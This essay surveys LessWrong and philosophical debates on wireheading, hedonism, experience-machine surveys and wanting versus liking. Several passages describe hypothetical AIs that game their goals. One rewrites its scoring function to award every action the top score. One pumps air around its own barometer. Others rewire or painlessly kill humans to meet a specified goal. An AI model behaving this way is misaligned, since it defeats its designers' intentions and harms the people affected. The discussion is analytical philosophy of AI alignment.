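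Benthamite's claim about pain makes most sense if some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants, a position that philosophers call moral realism. Another commenter, whom the others called Toby, thought LessWrong was overconfident in treating realism as nearly impossible. Toby cited a survey of philosophers in which 56.3 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent towards its denial. Someone then looked up the specialists in the foundations of ethics and found them much more evenly split, with 42.5 per cent for realism and 38.2 per cent against. Toby's warning is fair, but realism wouldn't by itself decide the argument about wireheading, because a realist can just as easily believe that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves as that pleasure is.

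In July 2011 Dai went further and asked whether human values are complex at all. People's behaviour is complex, but if our values are the ones we would endorse after enough thought, much of that behaviour might not reflect them. He considered boredom, one of Yudkowsky's main examples. He sometimes felt bored, but he saw no clear reason to turn the feeling into a preference, and sometimes he wished he bored less easily. When he asked himself why he might not want a future in which everyone happily repeated the same thing, he found an aversion to anything too easy. He suspected that this aversion came from a wish to look like a person who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that wish.

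A user called cousin_it replied that the result of reflection depends on where you start. A person who begins by protecting their values against simplification will end with different values from one who begins by relaxing that protection. Another commenter argued that human values are unlikely to be simple, because very few of the values a mind might have are simple. The commenter compared expecting a human brain to have simple values to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that at least some of the brain's complexity, such as a Tourette's sufferer's tendency to curse, is surely irrelevant to value, and that it would take a further argument to show that a substantial part of it is relevant.

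The most useful reply for the wireheading debate was that even hedonism isn't simple when written down. The programmer has to decide whether two identical blissful minds count twice, whether storing a larger number in a register makes a being happier, and how to compare infinite worlds. Utilitarians had made little progress on such questions in sixty years, but Dai thought they might do better now that they had a reason to be precise. He concluded that Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument could no longer show that a person who believes their own values are simple is mistaken. Defenders of complex value might have to settle for arguing that such a person's plans would be bad for everyone else.

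### The simulator nobody would buy

Early in February, a user called Psychohistorian answered denisbider and Sotala with a satire, *A Much Better Life?*. It is an internal memo from the Omega Corporation, which shares its name with the all-knowing being in many LessWrong thought experiments. The vice president for hedonic maximization is baffled that hardly anyone is buying the Much-Better-Life Simulator, which gives each customer the most enjoyable life they could have and erases the memory of entering it. People refuse even a free trial, and several say this is because they know they would never want to come back.

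Focus groups liked the off switch on an earlier model, but the company removed it, reasoning that no agent could reasonably want to interrupt a perfect life. The vice president now proposes to find everyone who can afford the machine, put them in it by force and bill their accounts. The vice president argues that they will immediately forget the coercion and be many times happier, so doing anything less "seems criminal". The memo ends with a worry that the company is missing something.

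The free trial is Dai's question in the form of a sales offer. The customers accept that they would like the simulator, but they are using their current values to judge a future in which they have lost touch with everything those values concern. They also see that the offer isn't a real trial, because nobody who tries the simulator would want to leave.

Psychohistorian makes the company look ridiculous but doesn't prove it wrong. A hedonist could answer that the customers are like people who refuse a painless operation that would save their lives. But the memo shows very well that the forced installation follows from the same premises as denisbider's treatment of dissenters. On those premises, the happier the machine makes people, the stronger the case for forcing it on them.

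### What people say when philosophers ask them

At about this time, philosophers began to run surveys on whether people would really refuse. Some suspected that people turn down Nozick's experience machine out of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation. In Nozick's version, keeping one's current situation also means staying in reality. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, separated the two by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave.

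Some of the students read that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 87 per cent of them chose to stay in the machine. Others read that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50 per cent chose to stay. A third group learned only that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, and 46 per cent stayed. If people cared above all about reality, far more of them should have left for Monaco. Bias towards the familiar is one possible explanation. Another is that leaving meant giving up every friend and relative they remembered, which a person can refuse to do for the same reason they would refuse to plug in. And 54 per cent of the third group left, with no promise of a better life and despite any bias towards the familiar.

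Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84 per cent of people refused the machine when he gave them a story close to Nozick's original. Many of their reasons had nothing to do with the value of reality, such as a fear that the machine would fail. When he removed the fear and the personal attachments by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, opinion divided fairly evenly.

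People's answers also depend on the method they are offered. In *Nozick's Experience Machine*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) reported that 29 per cent of people would plug in, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved how well they functioned in the real world. That last pill is closer to Pearce's raised mood set-point than to a wire.

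None of these studies offered anyone pure, permanent bliss, and people answering a questionnaire don't have to live with their choice. A hedonist like Toby, who wrote in 2007 that a pill might improve your life even if you fought to avoid it, can also dismiss the answers as irrelevant. But they matter a good deal to anyone who counts preferences. On Hindriks and Douven's figures, an AI that respected people's current wishes would plug in about three in ten and leave the rest alone, which is roughly the policy in the first row of the table.

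## 2011 and 2012: Two opposite conclusions from the brain's reward system

Surveys record what people say they would choose, but people can be wrong about what motivates them. In June 2011, Luke Muehlhauser tried to avoid this problem by using neuroscience. He argued in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* that research on the brain's reward system shows people want more than pleasure. A week later, on 18 June, the LessWrong user muflax asked in *Why No Wireheading?* what else a brain that learns from rewards could want.

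### Muehlhauser's two steps

Muehlhauser had a stock reply, which he also gave to people who told him that the desire for pleasure motivates everything we do. It began with a harsher version of Nozick's experience machine. Scientists offer you "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life, and will send you and the machine into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. Most people decline, noticing that they also want to visit Costa Rica and see the people they love succeed.

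The spaceship removes the fear that someone will switch the machine off, but it also leaves people alone, which gives them a new reason to refuse. One reader said the machine could make you feel that you had company, and that he would accept it. Another asked how much he would mind *being* alone, even if he never felt or believed that he was. He did mind, but he thought he would probably accept a machine that gave him a varied and happy simulated world if the only alternative were his present life. So a person can value something besides pleasure and still accept the machine, because the pleasure outweighs it.

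A third reader distrusted the refusals. He pointed to the pull of the online game *World of Warcraft* and predicted that if the machine were easy to get, "our streets would be deserted". He also guessed that the brain checks whether a pleasure has a real source, to keep people from getting lost in daydreams. In that case, people might refuse because they expect imaginary pleasures to be less pleasant. A hedonist could then call the refusal a mistake, since Muehlhauser had stipulated that the pleasure would be as great as possible.

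Muehlhauser accepted that such intuitions can mislead, so he turned to the experiments that separate wanting from liking and added one about salt. Rats gape in disgust at water saltier than the sea, but they lick their lips at it when their bodies run short of salt. Tindell and colleagues gave very salty doses to rats that were short of salt for the first time, and recorded brain activity that goes with wanting. These rats had never enjoyed intense salt, so remembered pleasure can't explain why they wanted it.

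He also explained why people confuse the two processes. Single neurons in the ventral pallidum can carry signals for wanting, liking and learning at different moments. Because wanting and liking usually occur together, people easily conclude that they want things only for the pleasure. Muehlhauser himself concluded that "we desire more than pleasure" and that an AI built to maximize pleasure would therefore not be friendly.

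One reader summarized the argument Muehlhauser was attacking: people intrinsically desire only pleasure, and a friendly AI should maximize whatever people intrinsically desire, so it should maximize pleasure. The reader agreed that the argument fails, but asked "who is making that argument?" and whether it was supposed to be the best case for hedonistic utilitarianism. Muehlhauser had met people who argued roughly this way. But Toby, the commenter who defended hedonism in 2007, had already denied that people desire only pleasure. His hedonism was a claim about what makes a life go well, and the salt experiment isn't evidence against that claim.

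Another reader suggested that people who claim to want travel and companionship may just want a dopamine hit as well as the pleasure. A proper machine would then stimulate the circuits for wanting, and maybe those for learning, along with the circuits for liking. The objection is strong. The laboratory experiments separated wanting from liking for sugar, salt and drugs. A cocaine craving is also a desire for something besides pleasure, and few people would want a friendly AI to satisfy it. To extend the finding to travel in Costa Rica and the success of loved ones, Muehlhauser still needs the intuition he started with, so the neuroscience can't replace it.

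### An instruction-following genie

Another reader expected people to repeat the mistake at a higher level by telling an AI to "maximize neural correlates of wanting" instead. Muehlhauser said he would write a separate post about that. He addressed it the next year in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a paper in an academic collection on the prospect of superintelligence, written for readers who might never have seen LessWrong. Muehlhauser and Helm called the machine a "superoptimizer" rather than a "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with honesty and modesty. By "superoptimizer" they meant only that the machine is extremely good at achieving whatever goal it has.

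In "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, forever and throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles you give it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, because the genie has no common sense. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it will fill the universe with what rationalist bloggers called orgasmium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

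The chapter then goes through several goals that a programmer might choose for a real machine. Its treatment of pleasure relies on a neuroscientific view that sensations are pleasant only when activity in the brain's hedonic hotspots adds a "pleasure gloss" to them. A machine could in principle add the gloss to anything. The last column of the table, which considers how a classical hedonistic utilitarian would respond, is not from the chapter.

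| Goal | What the machine might do | Would a hedonist object? |
|---|---|---|
| The most pleasure gloss on human sensations | Change people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as possible | Not to the feeling, but other minds might yield more pleasure |
| The highest reward signals in any mind, human or digital | Build trillions of tiny minds that each run a number up as high as it will go | Yes, if those minds feel nothing |
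| The least human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly | Yes, because all human pleasure would end |
| The most satisfied human desires | Change people so that they want only to lie on the ground | Yes, if they don't enjoy it |

Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why the machine would probably change people instead of building them a utopia. Each person's preferences are partly inconsistent, so no world could satisfy them all. Different people's preferences also conflict, and it would be easier to give everyone the same undemanding wish. Wei Dai had worried in 2010 about AIs that satisfy people by changing them, and the chapter adds reasons why even an AI that aimed to respect people's present wishes might still change them.

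The examples in the table also support the argument in different ways. A hedonist can regard the second row as a programming error, to be fixed with a better definition of pleasure. For the first row, the chapter relies on the reader's dislike of the result, and concludes from our negative reaction to worlds of maximal pleasure that pleasure "is not the only thing we value". Convinced hedonists either don't share that reaction or distrust it.

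The chapter supports its case with evidence from psychology as well as intuition. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One said he liked "her smile", although he had originally chosen a solemn face.

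This is good evidence that people can't simply tell a programmer what they value, but it also weakens the argument from the pleasure machine. If people invent reasons for choosing a face, they may also invent reasons for refusing the machine, possibly including the one about Costa Rica.

The chapter's proposed solution begins with desires about desires, such as Mary's wish that she didn't want cake. The chapter therefore recommends theories such as Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. One advantage it lists is that such a process might simplify people's values, since someone who could choose their preferences might stop demanding ice cream. But nothing in the argument guarantees that the simplifying will stop before only pleasure is left. A commenter on muflax's post had raised this possibility in 2011. He rejected wireheading, but he thought it wasn't obvious whether people would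 still reject it if they knew more and thought faster. He added that sceptics wouldn't accept that wireheading must be good just because the procedure had chosen it.

### What moves people and what is good for them

Scott Alexander, who had introduced LessWrong to the experiments on wanting and liking, returned to them on 9 July in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011). A reader had asked him why a mind would have two kinds of motivation. He suggested that liking is how it feels when a reward reinforces something we did, and wanting is how it feels to be motivated to do it. He warned that researchers in the field instead treat wanting and liking as separate systems. On his account, the two usually occur together because we are motivated to repeat what was rewarding, but one can occur without the other for three reasons.

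- *Context.* People who like popcorn may want it badly at the cinema, even on a diet, and not at all in a used car dealership. Their brains have learned to eat popcorn at the cinema, not to eat popcorn.
- *Unpredictable rewards.* A bad golfer spends most of a game annoyed with himself, but plays a good hole now and then and thinks he has finally got the hang of it. Rewards that come at irregular intervals are especially addictive, so he may keep playing a game he doesn't enjoy.
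- *Small delays.* A great novel takes a few pages to become enjoyable, whereas a book of one-line jokes is funny at once. Someone may know they would like the novel more and still reach for the jokes.

A formula that psychologists use for impatience shows how the third case works. In it, a reward of size *A* after *D* minutes has a present pull of *A*/(1 + *D*). Suppose the jokes are worth 2 immediately and the novel is worth 10 after nine minutes. With both books in reach, the jokes have a pull of 2 and the novel 10/10 = 1, so the reader picks the jokes. An hour earlier, the jokes would have had a pull of 2/61, or about 0.03, and the novel 10/70, or about 0.14, so the reader would have chosen the novel, even though neither book has changed.

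Alexander concluded that the language of preferences is not very useful in such cases. If he browses the web for half an hour because it would take ten seconds to fetch a book he is really enjoying, it isn't clear which he prefers. One commenter saw no problem, since a preference for popcorn can depend on where you are. Another thought Alexander was describing how people behave, and that they still need preferences to decide what to do. He wrote that the future can only turn out one way, so "we must form a specific idea about what to make it". An AI's designers have to do this whether or not psychologists find any stable preferences to copy.

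A hedonist can accept nearly everything in these posts. People want things that bring them no pleasure, and some give up a great deal to get them. Their wants vary with time and place, so an AI that maximized wanting might fill the world with slot machines. The hedonist only has to add that none of these wants makes a life better unless it leads to enjoyment. The research even helps hedonists answer one common objection, since it suggests why people are so often disappointed when they get what they want.

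Hedonists have to give up the popular argument that everybody already agrees with them in practice because everybody seeks only pleasure. Their critics have a similar problem, because a want that doesn't depend on pleasure may be a mere compulsion, and showing that it exists doesn't show that it deserves respect. Both sides need a further premise to get from what motivates people to what is good for them. One such premise is that a person's life goes better when they get what they would want on reflection. The experiments can help identify what people would want on reflection, but they can't establish that the premise is true.

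### The arguments muflax collected

muflax did not claim to be a convinced wirehead. The post asked for an explanation, because muflax respected many of the people who rejected wireheading and could not follow their reasons. It used the word in its strictest sense, a device that would find all the brain's reward circuits and stimulate them directly, like "a vastly improved heroin". "Reward" covered every enjoyable feeling, including excitement and the satisfaction of getting what one wants. Muehlhauser's point about wanting therefore made little difference to muflax, because the device would also supply the feeling of having one's wants fulfilled.

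muflax had gathered every argument against wireheading that seemed coherent, ranked them from "weak to very weak", and answered each in a line or two. One commenter then went through the list in order.

| Argument against wireheading | muflax's answer | The commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People don't always act to gain rewards | They predict rewards badly and make excuses afterwards | It counts only against devices that ignore complex desires |
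| We can enjoy something and want to stop, or want to go on without enjoying it | muflax couldn't remember doing either | He was enjoying writing his comment while wishing he were cooking lunch |
| A wireheaded person would no longer be the same person | Why does keeping the same self matter? | An agent with no wish to keep its goals would achieve nothing |
| "I don't want it" | How do you know what you want? | In the same way that we know what we feel |
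| Most people refuse when asked | Majority intuitions are biased | What better way is there to find out what people want? |
| Our true self is the one that makes detached, long-range judgements, and it favours complex activities | The opposite is equally plausible | The argument is plausible to anyone who has acted against their own better judgement |
| An imagined wireheaded future seems to lack something | This is only a story designed to prompt an intuition | Such stories are sometimes the only arguments available |
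| Society disapproves | So what? | He doubted that anyone on LessWrong would rely on this |

muflax's weakest answer is the one about enjoying and wanting. A good deal of evidence shows that the two can come apart, and another reader recommended trying nicotine addiction. muflax first suspected that people who complain of watching cat videos all day against their will are telling a flattering story about what they really prefer. The commenter asked why, in that case, so many people fight such habits in private, where there is nobody to impress. muflax called this a good point and admitted to having no explanation that made sense.

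Muflax was right to be cautious about majority opinion, because the answers change so much with the wording of the question. But the commenter was also right that people's considered statements, though biased, are evidence of what they want, and muflax offered no better evidence.

The deepest disagreement was over the fourth row. muflax compared people who talked about "valuing" the world outside their heads to people who talked about feeling the presence of the Holy Ghost. They sensed something and made a very specific claim about its source, when for all they knew it was indigestion. muflax wanted to know what process creates these values, how anyone can tell what a value is about, and how they would find out if they were wrong. muflax proposed instead that people predict which actions will bring rewards and drop the ones that don't. If muflax got something and felt no reward, the natural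 conclusion would be that the prediction had been bad, not that the thing was valuable for its own sake.

In the discussion, muflax used this to argue that human minds are built on reinforcement and that minds of that kind "should always wirehead if they can", so the fact that many people object needs explaining. A separate system for valuing states of the world would explain it, but muflax thought that hypothesis was complex. Known habits, such as misdescribing one's own motives or trying to look good, would explain it more simply. It also seemed odd to muflax that some people should maximize reward while others maximize something else, when they all run on essentially the same hardware.

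### The paperclip machine and the thermostat

One reader replied with the simplest agent he could think of, a paperclip maximizer. It takes whichever action its model of the world predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Suppose it could rewrite that model so that the expected number of paperclips became astronomically large. It would evaluate this action with its current model, which predicts that changing an estimate makes no paperclips. If building a factory would produce a million, the machine would build the factory instead.

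This is a good answer to the question of what it could mean to value something external. The machine has a model of the world and a rule that scores the modelled world by the number of paperclips in it. All the calculation happens inside the machine, but the score comes from a prediction about the world. muflax had suggested that people confuse their feelings about predicted states of the world with caring about the states themselves, but the paperclip machine can value those states without having any feelings.

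muflax answered that this depends on how the machine works. It might instead be "a paperclip-thermostat", driven purely by feedback. A thermostat responds to the reading on its sensor, so it would be content if somebody held a match under the sensor in a freezing house. A paperclip machine of this kind would imagine setting its internal counter to an enormous number, find that this gave enormous positive feedback, and do it. muflax accepted that the other design was possible, but saw no evidence that humans were like that.

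The reader thought such a thermostat would be far too stupid to be a model of a person, because an agent that can't tell its imagination from reality couldn't think abstractly. muflax agreed that the design was fairly stupid, but replied that evolution had produced it and that it had worked well on the savannah, where no one had the neuroscience to exploit it. The reader asked who muflax thought had invented neuroscience, and argued that humans can plainly distinguish paperclips from expected paperclips, or the two of them could not have been having the conversation. muflax granted this too, but said that being able to draw a distinction doesn't mean caring about it, since muflax could tell apart hundreds of typefaces and did not expect any of them to be a terminal value.

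Each of them is partly right. The paperclip machine shows that valuing the world is coherent, so muflax can't win by dismissing the idea as meaningless. The typefaces show that people's ability to form the idea doesn't prove they value the world. The remaining question, how human brains choose, is a factual one.

Muehlhauser and Helm report research suggesting that human choices come from at least two kinds of valuation. The first, called model-free, strengthens whatever actions were followed by reward in the past, regardless of where they lead now. The second, called model-based, produces goal-directed behaviour, probably by using mental representations of desired states of affairs. The model-free process is fairly similar to muflax's thermostat, and the model-based one is closer to the paperclip machine. If everyone has both processes, it is less puzzling that the same hardware can produce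 muflax's two kinds of people, since people may differ in which process they identify with.

That doesn't quite refute muflax, because a model-based planner could still use its model only to predict its own feelings. It might imagine the daughter's recovery and score that outcome by the relief it would feel. But the argument about resources is then no longer convincing, because a creature that plans needs a model of the world anyway. Scoring outcomes by how they would feel also requires a model of its own reactions, so that design doesn't obviously use fewer resources.

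The inference from "built on reinforcement" to "should wirehead" is weaker still. Rewards may shape a person's aims without being what the person aims at. Parents who praise a child for telling the truth may raise an adult who tells the truth even when nobody will praise her. muflax could answer that the adult's conscience now supplies the reward, but many honest people would refuse a pill that let them lie and feel as good as if they had told the truth.

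Tomasik observes that natural selection also works against organisms that can fake their own reward signals, because rewards exist to motivate behaviour that helps genes to spread. Drug addicts who care more about the next dose than about food or sex, for example, are less likely to have descendants. He thinks wireheading may be fairly uncommon among minds in general, but says he has no confident answer.

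Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), applied the distinction to himself. He had given examples of artificial agents that score outcomes in a model of the world and don't choose to delude themselves, and he said he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict for the same reason. He predicts from his model of the world that the drug would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his wife, and he judges that future by his present motives. This is one man's introspection, which muflax would distrust, but it explains the common reaction to wireheading without appealing to indigestion.

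### Power, control and death

Another commenter conceded half of muflax's case. For pleasures such as the taste of good food, he saw no real justification for refusing the wire, because "the semblance of pleasure is pleasure". But he argued that evolution has also made us enjoy having money, knowledge, physical skill and influence over other people, which are useful for getting other things. A thorough wireheading would make him delight in knowledge and athletic ability he didn't have. "The semblance of power is not power," he wrote, so some of the pleasures would be a lie.

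This probably explains much of the revulsion people feel, but it has two weaknesses as a justification. First, if knowledge and strength matter only because they get us other things, a wirehead whose needs a machine will always meet has lost nothing by lacking them. The commenter anticipated this objection and said that people have come to value these means as ends, but that is the claim muflax wanted him to justify. Second, the strict form of wireheading doesn't have to deceive anyone.

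Another reader, who didn't mention deception, also said that he would prefer control to pleasure, even though a blissful version of himself would be more satisfied. He adapted John Wesley's advice to earn, save and give all you can, changing "give" to something like "control". The commenter who had worked through muflax's list supposed that one part of the mind seeks immediate rewards while another makes long-term plans, and that wireheading has a bad name because it sounds like the permanent dictatorship of the first part over the second. He guessed that the planning part would value keeping some control more than any amount of pleasure, and that this might be true of all humans.

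It isn't true of all humans, because it wasn't true of muflax. muflax had a Buddhist background, had enjoyed deep absorption in meditation, and thought of wireheading as liberation from suffering. muflax wrote that losing conscious control "does not bother me in the least", but still worried that wireheading might be very good without being the best thing available, and that a wirehead would never find out. Both came to think that different experiences had given them different intuitions. That seems right, and it makes muflax's demand for one answer that fits every human look less reasonable.

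Others said that wireheading is death. In one commenter's version, a person walks into a room and never comes out, and nothing they do affects the world again. They might as well have had their brains dashed out on the floor, even if their body keeps breathing. A second commenter saw little difference between being wireheaded and being shot and replaced by a separate blissful thing.

For everyone else, this is nearly correct. The wirehead's friends have lost them, and they no longer contribute to any project they were working on. But the argument depends on defining a life by its effects on others, and by that standard a contented patient with severe dementia and no visitors left is almost dead already. Few people would accept that, or would think it made no difference whether the patient was contented. The second commenter's version is better because it rests on identity. If a person is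 partly made up of what they care about, something that no longer cares about any of it may not be the same person, and the bliss would then belong to someone else. muflax's answer, that it isn't clear why the self should be preserved, fits Buddhism, but it also removes any selfish reason to want the wire.

### Who has to prove what

The reader with the paperclip machine thought muflax had the burden of proof backwards. An agent's own mind is a tiny part of the universe, he argued, so most possible minds would care mainly about other things. He didn't feel that he wanted to be a wirehead. Since the idea started with a low probability and he saw no evidence for it, he asked, "why has this even been promoted to my attention?" muflax replied that human minds were produced by reinforcement, not drawn at random from all possible minds, and that wireheading was the natural thing to expect from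 minds of that kind.

muflax is right that the sample isn't random, which disposes of the reader's starting probability. But when muflax said there was no evidence that humans value the outside world, the reader answered that his saying so was evidence. It is, though how much depends on how often people misreport themselves. Suppose you think it equally likely that a person does or doesn't value only their own rewards. Suppose also that 90 per cent of people with other values would say no to the wire, and so would 60 per cent of those without them, because the idea sounds disreputable. When the person says no, the probability that they value only their rewards falls from 50 per cent to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.45), or 40 per cent. A refusal is weak evidence if you expect people to be embarrassed, and strong evidence if you don't.

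One commenter answered by copying muflax's post with "torture" in place of "wireheading" and "painium" in place of "orgasmium". The point of the parody is that if not wanting something is no reason to reject it, nobody can say what is wrong with agony either. Someone who thinks we know the value of pleasure and pain directly from how they feel will say that no further justification is needed. That is a reasonable place to stop, but so is the mother's conviction that her son's life matters. muflax expected other people's values to have a kind of justification that reward doesn't have either.

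The burden of justification also depends on what someone proposes to do. A volunteer who wants a wire owes strangers very little explanation, but someone who wants an AI to wirehead everyone owes them a great deal, because the change would be irreversible and most people currently object. muflax had no such plan, and remarked that a real wirehead would see no point in persuading anyone.

In another LessWrong thread, a commenter now shown as anonymous, apparently muflax, described being tempted by wireheading and then finding a flaw in the reasoning. In the commenter's example, an AI reads its own source code. One function takes a list of possible actions, each with a score, and returns the one with the highest score. The function works the same way whatever the actions are, so an AI trying to satisfy it would add a dummy action with the highest possible score. That is wireheading, and it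 looks like a sensible improvement.

But the code also contains a function that scores each action by criteria such as how many paperclips it leads to. Rewriting that function to give every action the top score would satisfy the function that chooses actions but defeat the purpose of the scoring. The commenter saw no good reason to identify with the part that chooses, except that its goals are much easier to work out. Humans are often hypocritical and mistaken about their own criteria, so nobody could say exactly what the scoring part of a human mind values. The commenter left open whether human brains have such a part, and still couldn't see how a firing neuron could be about anything outside the head, but ended by "retracting my endorsement of wireheading" until the problem was clearer.

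## From late 2012 to 2026: What counts as wireheading, and later defences of engineered bliss

While muflax was asking for a good reason to refuse the wire, others were looking for a theory that gave acceptable answers about who should have one. In June 2012 Jeff Kaufman, who promoted effective charitable giving, compared the two main kinds of utilitarianism by what each implies about wireheading. He imagined it starting as a luxury retirement, in which people would work hard for fifteen years, plug in at about 30, and pay others to look after their bodies. If the price fell far enough, a charity that bought wires for poor people might create more happiness than the best charities working against suffering.

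If only happiness matters, a government should also wire the few people who refuse, since the harm of forcing them would be small compared with decades of bliss. Kaufman found this repellent and tried counting preferences instead, but that gave bad answers too. A small child may strongly want a glowing coal, but no parent should hand it over. Counting preferences could also excuse heavy drinking during pregnancy, because an early fetus has no preferences to weigh against the mother's. Counting future preferences could cover both cases, but it would also count in favour of forced wireheading, since people wired against their will would then strongly want to stay wired. Kaufman ended without an answer, though he thought happiness came closer than preferences to matching his intuitions.

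A commenter pointed out that the fetus will be born whether or not its mother drinks, so her drinking harms someone who will exist, whereas the contented wirehead will exist only if somebody performs the operation. Refusing to operate therefore disappoints nobody, just as deciding not to have a child disappoints no child.

He supported this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone addicts you to a drug that feels neither good nor bad and only makes you strongly want more of it, then gives you a lifetime's supply. You now have many more satisfied desires, but your life is no better. Parfit explained that people also have global preferences, which are preferences about what desires to have, and that a new desire adds nothing to a life if it violates them. Another reader replied that if each dose does a little good, enough doses must eventually outweigh the harm of the addiction.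 The commenter thought such a desire was more like a debt, and that paying a debt in full only brings you back to zero.

This is a good reply to anyone who justifies forced wireheading by the wirehead's later approval. It is less effective against a hedonist, because Parfit's drug gives no pleasure. If every dose were ecstatic, many people would be less sure that the addict's life was no better. A preference utilitarian also has to judge how strong each preference is. Tomasik, who compared the same two theories, discussed the possibility that people in extreme suffering have a seemingly infinite preference for it to stop. That would move a preference utilitarian towards Pearce's priority on ending suffering.

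### Anja's definition

In November 2012 a LessWrong user called Anja suspected that much of the dispute was about words and proposed a definition of wireheading. It had to fit the usual examples: the rat with its lever, heroin and Huxley's soma, Nozick's experience machine, and an AI that rewrites its own goal so that it always gets the top score. Anja thought each involved "counterfeit utility".

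In Anja's account, an agent predicts the effects of possible actions and takes the one that scores highest by some evaluation procedure. Scoring every outcome exactly would take too much computation, so the agent relies on a substitute that is easier to compute and usually rises and falls with what it really values. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from reality, and its substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. It wireheads *itself* if it deliberately looks for such gaps or creates them.

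Whether a blissful person is wireheaded therefore depends on what that person values, as these cases show.

| What happens | What the person ultimately values | Wireheaded? |
|---|---|---|
| A parent takes a drug that produces a false belief that an ill daughter is well | The daughter's health | Yes |
| A parent takes the same drug | Believing that she is well | No |
| An electrode gives someone intense pleasure, and they give up everything else for it | Pleasure, friendship and discovery | Yes |
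| An electrode does the same for someone else | Only pleasure | No |
| An electrode gives someone a craving that they mistake for pleasure | Only pleasure | Yes |

The last row describes a hedonist with the kind of electrode that Scott Alexander worried about in 2010. The electrode doesn't give the hedonist what a hedonist values, so the definition explains why the difference between wanting and liking matters even to someone who wants only bliss.

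The fourth row annoyed one reader, who couldn't accept a definition under which a person with a wire in their head for pleasure might not be a wirehead. A defender agreed that this followed, provided the person was right about their own values. He also gave the opposite case, a man who loves sweets but forces down healthy food he hates because he wrongly believes that people eat only for nutrition. Under the definition, that man is wireheaded, though few people would call him that.

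Another reader feared that the definition made everyone a wirehead, since diet soda and contraception both satisfy urges without serving their evolutionary purpose. Anja answered that this follows only if you consider your true utility function to be genetic fitness. Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between people and machines. When a person wireheads, one part of the personality gets its way at the expense of others, whereas an AI that games its goal is doing exactly what its design specifies and fails only by the standard of its programmers' intentions. For example, an AI built to raise the air pressure might pump air into a box around its own barometer without violating its design. Armstrong (2019) made the same point in the title of *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*.

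Anja's definition makes the whole argument depend on a person's "true utility", and nobody in the thread had a reliable way to find out what that is. One commenter said he could sign a statement declaring that a wire was best for him. Anja replied that people don't need to know their utility function exactly, because an "icky feeling" can tell them that they are acting against their real goals. But muflax had asked people to justify that icky feeling. The definition does make the disagreement clearer, because two people who agree about what an electrode does can see that they differ over what its owner values, but they can't use it to work out who is right.

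David Pearce joined the thread to object to the word "counterfeit". He wrote that pain from damaged nerves often signals nothing useful, yet nobody thinks that makes it less bad, and he asked why bliss that signals nothing should be any less good. His comparison is a good argument against the idea that pleasure needs a proper cause to be worth having. It doesn't show that someone who gives up friends and discoveries for such bliss has made a good exchange, because even entirely real bliss can be worth less than what they gave up.

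### Was the forum against orgasmium?

In January 2013 a reader asked on LessWrong whether the forum was now "collectively anti-orgasmium". The reader argued that, leaving aside the effects on other people, refusing to become orgasmium is a mistake in hedonistic utilitarian terms, because orgasmium is by definition more pleasant than anything else a person could be. The reader compared Yudkowsky's wish to make real discoveries to a dying woman's refusal of antibiotics to keep her body natural, and considered both choices misguided, though not strictly wrong.

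The comparison drew two good replies. The first was that the woman is confused about the word "natural" and would probably take the antibiotics if she knew more chemistry and medicine, whereas Yudkowsky had granted every fact about the discovery pill and still didn't want it. The second was that refusing orgasmium does produce less pleasure, but this is a reason to accept it only if you already want the most pleasure.

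A third reply should worry hedonists more, because it relies on their own standard. Designing the best possible orgasmium would take a great deal of science, and nobody could be sure the result was the best. Once everyone had become orgasmium, no one would be left to find a better design or discover a flaw in hedonism. This is a strong reason for delay but a weaker objection to the final state, since a hedonist could leave some researchers, or an unconscious machine, to continue the search.

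Opinion on the forum was divided. Another reader said that if someone looked after his body and there were no starving children left to help, he would probably take a pill that made him believe he was living an adventure. He thought a universe of brains imagining adventures was the same as a universe of adventures, though it looked less appealing from outside. Someone replied that he had assumed away the main objection, because some people want to be able to affect how much good there is, and a pill would only make them believe they could.

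### Would an intelligent machine use the drip?

In most of these arguments, an AI told to make people happy would wirehead them. Richard Loosemore, a scientist at Wells College in New York State, thought this absurd. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) attacked a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He was equally scornful of Muehlhauser's example of a machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this, so he found it odd to call the machine superintelligent.

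His argument, which he had also made in online discussions in 2013, runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine that can outwit the human race must be good at understanding subtle matters, including what people say and why they resist.
2. Such a machine would know that nearly everyone objects to the drip, and that people have always thought happiness more complicated than a level of dopamine.
3. It would also know that its own reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short.
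4. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond doubt, a rule that Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
5. No coherent intelligence could follow that rule while knowing the facts in step 3.

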